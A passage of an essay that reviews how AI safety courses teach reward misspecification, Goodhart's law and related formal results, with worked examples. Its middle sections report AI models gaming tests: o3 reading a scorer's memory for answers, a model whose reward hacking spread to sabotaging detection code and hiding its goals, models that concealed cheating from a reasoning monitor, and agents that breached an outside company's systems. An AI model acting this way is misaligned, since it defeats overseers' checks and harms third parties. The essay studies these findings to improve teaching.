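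Krakovna and colleagues call these behaviours common. The list cannot show this, because nobody counted the projects in which nothing went wrong. If the 60 cases came from 6,000 projects, the rate would be 1%, but if they came from 600,000, it would be 0.01%. People are also more likely to list strange and funny cases. But many researchers fix these problems and never mention them, so the true number of cases must be much higher than 60.

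The collection by Lehman and colleagues has a similar limitation. They asked for anecdotes on digital evolution mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. They think the most common surprise in their field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for. This is an informed opinion from people who have seen many experiments, but they did not measure how common such gaps are.

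What belongs on such a list is also partly a matter of judgement. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped Lego block on a spectrum with AlphaGo's move 37, an unexpected move that proved pivotal in the program's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Both were surprising ways to achieve a stated objective. People admired the move because it helped to win the game, which was what they wanted. Krakovna and colleagues say they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. In practice, designers decide after seeing the result, and some may only then work out what they wanted.

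The list can show that misspecification takes many forms. A student who reads 60 cases will start to recognise recurring mistakes, such as an unrealistic assumption about a simulator. Lehman and colleagues warn that hindsight makes such mistakes look more predictable than they were. A teacher could avoid this by describing only the goal and the reward, and asking students to predict the outcome before revealing it.

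### Exams, screen time and rats

Many materials introduce the problem with examples about people. Krakovna and colleagues use a student who copies homework, and *Week 6* uses a two-hour exam, screen time on social media, and gross domestic product as a measure of happiness. Hendrycks uses the bounty on rats in Hanoi.

The historian Michael Vann found records of the rat bounty in French colonial archives. Teachers often tell a similar story about colonial Delhi, where people supposedly bred cobras to collect a bounty on them. That story is much more doubtful, since people who retell it rarely cite evidence from the time. It shows the same thing as the rat bounty, so teachers can safely leave it out.

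Screen time is a real metric, but as with YouTube's watch time, it is unclear whose goal it stands for. *Week 6* gives the goal of social media as connecting people and making a profit, and longer sessions may serve the profit goal well. A more accurate measure of what the company wants would not help users whose interests conflict with the company's. Happiness and gross domestic product make a weak example for a different reason, which is that governments have many other aims, so nobody optimises gross domestic product the way a training algorithm optimises a reward.

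These analogies all explain Goodhart's law well, but they can mislead students about machines. The residents of Hanoi understood what the government wanted, but they already wanted to earn money, and the bounty gave them a new way to do it. In reinforcement learning, the reward shapes what the system tends to do in the first place. The creatures that fell over had no separate goal and were not disobeying anyone.

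The remedies differ too. A school can tell pupils why copying is wrong, appeal to their honesty or punish them, but none of these would have affected the boat. Explaining a task's purpose makes sense only for a system that can use the explanation, as present language models can. In that respect, the analogy with people fits the newest cases better than the older examples it is usually used to introduce.

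### Frontier models that cheat on tests

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* in June 2025. BlueDot Impact includes it among the main resources for the first unit of its technical course. METR had given leading models automatically scored programming and research tasks, and some models raised their scores by interfering with the scoring. In one task, OpenAI's model o3 was supposed to speed up a piece of code. Instead, it searched the scoring program's memory for the answer the program had already computed, and returned that.

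METR reported how often o3 cheated, whereas the older collections give no rates. On RE-Bench, a small set of AI research tasks, o3 cheated in about 30% of 128 runs. On a larger set of software tasks, it cheated in fewer than 1% of more than 1,000 runs. METR suggested that this was partly because models could see the whole scoring function in RE-Bench. Because the rates differ so much, a single rate of reward hacking for a model means little without a description of the tasks.

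The experiment is small enough for a student to repeat. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes a one-week project by a software engineer taking BlueDot's technical course. On a task about speeding up training, o3 cheated in all ten runs, according to a language model that judged them. Clearer instructions did not help, but a fuller description of the situation reduced the number to three in ten. If that description had no effect, a drop at least this large would happen by chance about once in 650 tries. The participant also found signs that o3 was aware of being evaluated, so the result may not carry over to ordinary use. The counts also depend on the judge's accuracy.

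This is a stronger case than the boat race in several ways. METR wrote its scorers to measure task success, so they were serious proxies, although some had exploitable bugs. The models could also recognise that they were doing something wrong. When METR asked o3 whether this kind of behaviour matched users' intentions, it answered no, while the boat-racing agent could not answer questions at all. Later that summer, AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR find many more cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

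Outsiders can't tell whether the objective or the generalisation was at fault without the training records. METR's scores had no influence on o3's training, so they cannot have taught it to cheat. OpenAI may have rewarded similar tricks during training, in which case the training objective was faulty. Alternatively, o3 may have learned a general habit of pursuing high scores from rewards that were mostly correct. The cheating shows that a user who gives such a model an automatic check and then trusts the result may be making a mistake, but it doesn't show how much harm the same habit would do outside a test environment.

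### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a 2025 study by Anthropic and Redwood Research, examined what else a model learns when training rewards it for cheating. The researchers gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming environments from Anthropic's own training that they knew a model could exploit. One trick was to end a program early with a signal that all the tests had passed. As expected, the model learned to cheat. At about the same point in training, it also began to behave badly in tests unrelated to passing programming tasks.

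In one of these tests, the researchers asked the model to work on code for detecting reward hacking, and it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. When they asked about its goals, about half of its answers involved reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding those goals. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in conversations, but the model still misbehaved in some longer tasks as an agent.

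One surprisingly simple remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It went on cheating but misbehaved 75% to 90% less in the other tests. This suggests that by cheating against instructions, the model had learned to behave like the sort of system that ignores instructions, and that permission to cheat made this lesson weaker.

The study contains both kinds of fault. The tests were a serious attempt to measure good programming, but they rewarded bad programs, so the objective was wrong. No reward had ever encouraged sabotage, so the sabotage came from generalisation. Students who are asked to choose one label for the whole study will argue about words. Teachers would do better to ask them to identify the faulty reward first, and then the behaviour that the reward does not explain.

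Of the examples in these courses, this one most directly supports claims about severe harm, because it shows how a small flaw in a reward could lead to sabotage of safety work. However, the researchers taught the model the tricks in advance and chose environments where those tricks would work, so the study shows what can happen under favourable conditions but does not measure how often it happens in normal training. The sabotage took place in tests, and the simple remedy is a reason for some optimism.

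### Where students meet each example

| Example | Materials that use it |
|---|---|
| Vacuum cleaner, self-driving car, chess program | Russell and Norvig |
| King Midas | Russell and Norvig; Krakovna and colleagues |
| Boat race | Center for AI Safety textbook; Krakovna and colleagues; *Week 6*; Broadview Press |
| Grasping hand | Center for AI Safety textbook; Krakovna and colleagues; OpenAI's post, in MAIA and *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* |
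| Falling creatures | Krakovna's longer list |
| Flipped Lego block | Krakovna and colleagues; DeepMind's workbook |
| Exams or homework | Krakovna and colleagues; *Week 6* |
| Screen time or watch time | Center for AI Safety textbook; *Week 6* |
| Rat bounty | Center for AI Safety textbook and website |
| Health-care costs | Center for AI Safety textbook |
| Answers that misled human judges | MAIA; *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum*; Princeton; Saarland |
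| METR's 2025 report | BlueDot Impact |
| Anthropic and Redwood's 2025 study | MAIA |

Any course that assigns Krakovna's article includes several of these examples, which helps explain why cases from 2016 and 2017 are still so common. Among the AI cases in the table, only the health-care algorithm is known to have seriously affected people outside a laboratory, and it is doubtful whether that was gaming.

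A more recent incident could fill this gap. In July 2026, AI agents in a security evaluation broke into an outside company's systems. METR reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Neither BlueDot Impact's unit nor MAIA's week on outer alignment lists a reading about it, but both reading lists predate the incident.

The incident would make a good addition because the agents harmed someone who had no part in the evaluation. Students could also compare it with the boat race, since the boat could only drive around a lagoon, whereas these agents could reach systems that their evaluators never meant them to touch. But students should be slow to label the incident, because one incident is not enough to show why the agents were interested in the scorer. The interest might come from rewards for high scores in training, or from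 a habit that the agents carried into a new situation.

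## Formal results and questions the materials leave out

The standard examples show that imperfect proxies can fail, but give little idea of when or how badly. Four papers offer partial answers. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways in which a measure can stop working. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) proves a theorem about objectives that omit something people value. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) identifies conditions under which a proxy cannot be hacked. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) measures how those effects change as agents become more capable.

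### Required, optional or absent

The 2022 curriculum's week on misalignment includes three of the four papers, all among twelve further readings that Ngo says are not compulsory. He gives no summaries or reading times for them, and misspells Zhuang as "Zhang". The fourth paper, by Skalse and colleagues, is not on that week's lists.

The following year, BlueDot Impact's *Reward misspecification and instrumental convergence* included none of the four, even as optional reading. Its core list did include the theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which Ngo had offered as an optional video.

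Optional readings seem to reach few people. Jones found that further resources in BlueDot's March 2024 course rarely had more than 20 readers each, excluding those that had once been core or that an exercise referred to. He notes that some participants may not have recorded their optional reading, and that the 20 may be the most engaged people on the course. The figure comes from a later edition with different readings, so it doesn't show how many people read Manheim and Garrabrant in 2022, but it does suggest that making a reading optional is closer to leaving it out than to requiring it.

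*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* covers Goodhart's law and objectives that omit things people value, but without the mathematics. Hendrycks cites Skalse and colleagues for the concept of optimisation pressure, and takes his motorway example from Pan and colleagues. The references for the first seven chapters include neither of the other two papers.

Russell and Norvig's fourth edition came out before three of the papers, so it is unfair to fault the book for omitting them.

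| Result | Russell and Norvig | *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* | Ngo, 2022, week 2 | BlueDot Impact, 2023 unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four variants of Goodhart's law | Not in the free extracts | Goodhart's law, without the variants | Optional | Not listed |
| Omitted attributes | Published later | The idea in words | Optional | Not listed |
| Unhackable proxies | Published later | Cited for a different point | Not listed | Not listed |
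| Effects of capability | Published later | Traffic example only | Optional | Not listed |

University courses come closer. Two of the seven discussed earlier assign the paper on over-optimisation curves, and another lectures on performance guarantees for RLHF.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant's categories expand on an earlier post by Garrabrant. The examples here use the tutoring program.

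| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking the highest score also picks out luck | The lesson plan with the best marks in a trial was partly lucky |
| Extremal | The proxy and the goal come apart outside the range where people compared them | Marks tracked understanding in ordinary classes, but not after a term of past papers |
| Causal | Raising the proxy does not raise the goal, although the two were correlated | Curious pupils ask more questions and learn more, so the program pushes every pupil to ask questions |
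| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the measure | A school that wants a high ranking leaks the test paper |

Regressional error is the easiest to calculate, and works like the random noise in a reward model discussed earlier. If a lesson plan's true value and the noise in its score are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, a plan that scores 3 has an expected true value of 3/(1 + 1) = 1.5. The company should expect the plan to be worth less than its score, but should still choose the plan with the highest score. Averaging four independent tests would cut the noise variance to ¼, and a plan that scores 3 would then have an expected true value of 3/(1 + ¼) = 2.4.

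The relationship between score and value changes if very large errors are possible. Suppose one plan in a thousand has a loophole that adds exactly 10 points in place of the usual noise. A score of 3 still predicts a value of 1.5, because a plan with the loophole almost never scores that low. But a plan that scores 10 almost certainly has the loophole, and its expected value is 0, the same as that of a plan chosen at random. A company that had seen only ordinary scores would have no warning of this.

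Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a more general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If a reward's errors have heavy tails, meaning that huge errors are too common, a system can earn an enormous reward without doing any better at the real task, even under the KL penalty that developers use in RLHF. If the errors are independent and light-tailed, weakening the penalty improves real performance. The reward models they tested seemed to have light tails, but future sources of reward might not.

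Distinguishing the four variants is useful because they call for different remedies. More tests reduce regressional error but don't help if the exam paper leaks. An experiment that prompts some pupils to ask questions and leaves others alone would reveal the causal mistake. But the categories can overlap. For example, the flipped Lego block could count as causal or extremal. The health-care algorithm arguably fits none of the four, because its proxy was poor from the start.

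### Objectives that omit something people value

Suppose a city council has an AI system that divides a budget of 10 between roads, *x*, and parks, *y*. Residents' wellbeing is U = √*x* + √*y*, but the council's proxy counts only roads. At the start, the city spends 2 on each and leaves 6 unspent.

| Roads | Parks | Proxy | U = √*x* + √*y* | U = ln *x* + ln *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 1.39 |
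| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4.24 | 2.77 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 | No lower limit |

The system first spends the unused money on roads, which helps everyone. Once that money runs out, it can raise its score only by taking money from parks, and wellbeing (U) falls from 4.24 to 3.16. Giving 5 to each would have produced the highest U, 4.47.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this pattern is general under the following assumptions. The world has a fixed number of attributes, each with a minimum level. People always prefer more of every attribute, but increasing any attribute uses up limited resources. The proxy rises with the attributes it includes and ignores at least one other. The system keeps optimising as long as it can improve its score. Under these assumptions, if the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the system could reduce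 it and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes.

How much this matters depends on how bad the minimum is. With square roots, the city ends up better off than it started, despite losing its parks. With the logarithms in the last column, wellbeing falls without limit as park spending approaches zero, and no amount of road-building can make up for having no parks. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that every incomplete proxy leads to unlimited losses only when, roughly, each attribute is indispensable in this way.

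Russell had described the effect informally in a 2014 online discussion hosted by Edge, writing that a system will often push variables missing from its objective to extreme values. The theorem can be used to check when this happens. For example, the navigation program mentioned earlier will sacrifice scenery only if scenic roads are slower.

The paper also analyses two remedies. If the system has to leave parks as they are, it stops at (8, 2), which is a large improvement on the starting point. But someone has to identify and measure whatever the system must leave alone, which may be hard if the designers forgot about it originally. The council could also change the proxy, for instance by rewarding spending on parks once the roads are good enough and stopping the system at (5, 5), but it would have to notice in time that the proxy needed changing.

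### Proxies that nobody can hack

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy *unhackable* if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. Even a proxy that ranks every outcome correctly can fail to meet this standard.

Suppose the tutoring program can give three kinds of lesson.

| Lesson | True value U | Proxy V |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 9 |
| Excellent | 10 | 10 |

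The proxy V ranks the lessons in the right order, but it can still misrank programs. A program that always gives average lessons scores 9 on V, while its true value U is 1. A program that tosses a coin between poor and excellent lessons has an expected score of 5 on both. Switching from the coin-tossing program to the one that always gives average lessons raises V and lowers U, so the proxy is hackable.

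Skalse and colleagues prove that when a system can randomise freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or in the trivial case where one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. Potential-based shaping, which Russell and Norvig cover in chapter 22, is safe, but leaving terms out of a reward or ignoring small differences between outcomes generally isn't. The requirement is less strict when the system can choose only from a finite set of policies. In the example, a program that must always give the same kind of lesson cannot hack the proxy.

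Not every practical proxy is dangerous. The proxy in the table gives its highest score to excellent lessons, so a program that fully optimised it would do exactly what the company wants, and harm could occur only partway through training. Unhackability rules out any loss at any stage, which is a stricter requirement than most designers need.

### What happened as agents became more capable

Pan and colleagues tested whether more capable agents do more damage with a faulty reward in four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting restrictions during a pandemic, managing a patient's blood glucose and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They designed nine proxy rewards for them. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured the wrong thing and some covered too small an area or too short a time. The researchers varied capability by changing the size of the neural network,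 the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations.

In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents got better at earning the proxy. In four of these the fall was sudden, which Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*. In the motorway case, smaller networks let a car merge, and only larger ones learned to block the entrance. Hendrycks describes the blocked entrance but doesn't mention that the behaviour changed with network size, which was the point of the experiment.

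The results give some support to Russell and Norvig's claim that a wrong objective does more damage in a more intelligent system. But the pattern did not appear in the other four cases. A change can also look more sudden than it is if researchers test only a few levels of capability. Gao and colleagues' comparison of two model sizes, discussed earlier, does not support the claim either.

By current standards these were small agents that learned one task each, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest. A more recent comparison is *ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini. They gave language models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. Stronger models generally cheated more often. This fits Pan's results, but the two experiments measure different things, because Pan and colleagues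 trained agents on the faulty rewards, while Zhong and colleagues tested models that other developers had already trained.

### When is an imperfect proxy good enough?

*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* directly discusses how accurate a proxy is and how much optimization pressure it can withstand, but Hendrycks offers no way to calculate either.

Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan (2025) offer one in *Correlated Proxies*. They start from a *reference policy*, some existing way of behaving that people consider acceptable, and measure the correlation *r* between the proxy and the true reward under that policy. They then prove that

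true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²)χ²)) / *r*,

where *r* is positive and χ² measures how far the new policy departs from the reference. Both gains are in standard deviations. The reasoning is that one can split the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a part that is uncorrelated with it. A system can collect only so much of the second part without changing its behaviour a great deal.

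| Correlation | Departure from the reference (χ²) | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.38 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1.5 | −0.38 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 1.5 | −0.17 |

In the first row, the system must have improved. In the other two rows, it may have improved, but the guarantee is too weak to show it. The same proxy can therefore be good enough for modest changes but not for large ones. Applying the guarantee is difficult in practice because designers need to estimate *r*, which means measuring the true reward at least some of the time. The tutoring company could do this by having teachers interview a sample of pupils before it deploys the program.

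In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025) show that a learned reward can have a low average error on its test data and still produce a bad policy, because optimisation moves the system into situations that the data rarely covered. Penalties for departing from the original policy reduce the problem but don't remove it.

Whether a proxy is good enough also depends on the stakes. In his chapter on safety engineering, Hendrycks multiplies the probability of an accident by its severity. If a music recommender has a 30% chance of gaming its proxy, with a harm of 1, and an insulin pump has a 0.1% chance, with a harm of 10,000, the expected harms are 0.3 and 10. The pump is the greater risk even though its proxy is far more reliable. Hendrycks also dislikes talk of "solving" alignment and would rather make catastrophic risks negligible, such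 as a less than 0.01% chance of an existential catastrophe per century.

### How well do the remedies work?

The same chapter uses proxy gaming to illustrate how to reduce a risk. Developers can monitor a system for odd behaviour, limit its power so that mistakes do less harm, improve the proxy, or depend less on AI. The list is good, but Hendrycks gives no figures for how much any step would help, so a student cannot tell which to try first.

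Laidlaw and colleagues compared two penalties in several environments, including the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations that Pan and colleagues had used. A χ² penalty that compares both policies' actions and the situations they lead to generally prevented reward hacking better than the usual KL penalty, which compares only actions. Describing the situation more fully can also help, as it did with o3.

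Monitoring has more mixed results. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on programming tasks during training. A second model caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the first model's written reasoning, but 60% when it saw only the actions. The researchers then tried penalising the first model for reasoning that the monitor flagged. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer mentioned it in its reasoning.

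The monitor worked well until the model was trained against it, and then it became another proxy. Developers can therefore learn little from the 95% figure about how the monitor would perform as part of the reward. A course that presents monitoring as a remedy should include this result, because students might otherwise propose using the monitor as a training signal.

Designers can also plan for mistakes in the rewards they write. A reading in Harvard's session on reward hacking covers *inverse reward design*, in which a system treats the reward it was given as evidence of what the designers wanted in the situations they had in mind, and is cautious elsewhere. This approach resembles the assistance games in Russell and Norvig, but it starts from a written reward. It depends on assumptions about how designers choose rewards, which may be wrong.

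### Whose objective?

So far, U has stood for what the designers want. When a system affects many people, someone has to decide whose wishes count and how to combine them. Some of the materials cover this well.

*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* devotes a chapter to what AI systems should aim for. The chapter has separate sections on *revealed*, *stated* and *idealised preferences*, which are roughly what people choose, what they say they want, and what they would want with better information and more thought. It also covers *social welfare functions*, which combine many people's wellbeing into a single score.

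The choice of function can change the answer. Suppose the tutoring company has two lesson plans for a class of three, and knows exactly how much each pupil would gain.

| Plan | Gains for the three pupils | Sum | Smallest gain | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 1 | 21 | 1 | 7.32 |
| B | 6, 6, 6 | 18 | 6 | 7.35 |

Plan A gives the largest total gain. Plan B is better for the pupil who gains least, and it also scores slightly higher if the company adds up the square roots of the gains, which gives extra weight to small ones. The company has to decide what it means by a good result for the class. Measuring understanding more accurately would not settle that, because the company already knows the gains.

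The chapter also covers moral uncertainty, including how AI systems might use a *moral parliament*, in which delegates representing different ethical theories reach a joint decision. Russell and Norvig address the question too, through voting and other collective decisions, which they cover in their chapter on multiagent decision making.

The short courses give less space to aligning AI with groups of people. In two prompts, Ngo asks how to define an AI system's alignment with a group, and whether "what the human wants" means what people say, think or would think after longer reflection. Discussion groups can skip these prompts, and participants don't have to prepare for them. None of the sixteen titles in BlueDot Impact's 2023 unit refers to groups or conflicting preferences, although the discussions may have covered them.

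Courses that teach RLHF have a particular reason to include the question. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters differ in ways that are missing from the reward model's input, standard training combines their preferences by a voting rule called the Borda count. Under this rule, an answer earns a point from each rater for every alternative the rater ranks below it.

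Suppose each rater gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their last. If three raters rank answers A, B, C in that order and two rank them B, C, A, then A gets 6 points and B gets 7. B wins, although three of the five raters prefer A. That may be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks B last, but developers who combine rankings this way have chosen a voting rule, even if they didn't mean to.

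### Should introductory courses include the mathematics?

Introductory courses and textbooks have good reasons to leave out most formal results. Hendrycks wants his book to be accessible to people from many backgrounds. He uses formulas in only a few places, and says readers should be able to follow the main points without them. Someone who plans to work on AI policy doesn't need to know how to prove a theorem to understand why a company shouldn't reward a tutoring program for marks alone.

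Courses also have limited time. BlueDot Impact allowed 80 minutes for all eight core resources in its 2023 unit, and any one of the four papers could take up most of that. According to Jones, only 6% of responses to the 2024 course's final survey asked for more technical content, and some participants, especially in less technical groups, found the interpretability readings difficult.

Theorems can also mislead beginners. A student who remembers only the conclusion of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper may wrongly believe that any omission leads to disaster, and one who remembers only the conclusion of Skalse's may wrongly believe that every useful proxy is unsafe. A vivid example with sensible caveats might mislead students less than a half-remembered theorem.

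But the verbal versions leave out their conditions just as easily. Russell and Norvig's sentence about the negative consequences of an incorrect objective doesn't help readers see when it is false. The council example helps them see this using only square roots. Ngo expected participants in his course to have some fluency in basic statistics and mathematical notation, so most could presumably have followed the example.

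The survey is weaker evidence against mathematics than it looks. The 6% came from an open question about what wasn't great about the course, so some people who would have liked more technical material may have mentioned other complaints instead. Many participants said they most enjoyed the sessions on interpretability and on supervising advanced systems, because of their technical depth. BlueDot responded to the requests by adding optional technical exercises to three sessions, but few people will do them if they treat optional exercises as they treat optional readings.

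The best compromise is probably to require one small calculation and leave the proofs to university courses. Students could fill in the council's table using square roots, then logarithms, and explain why the same omission is tolerable in one case and disastrous in the other. This would take about ten minutes of a two-hour discussion.
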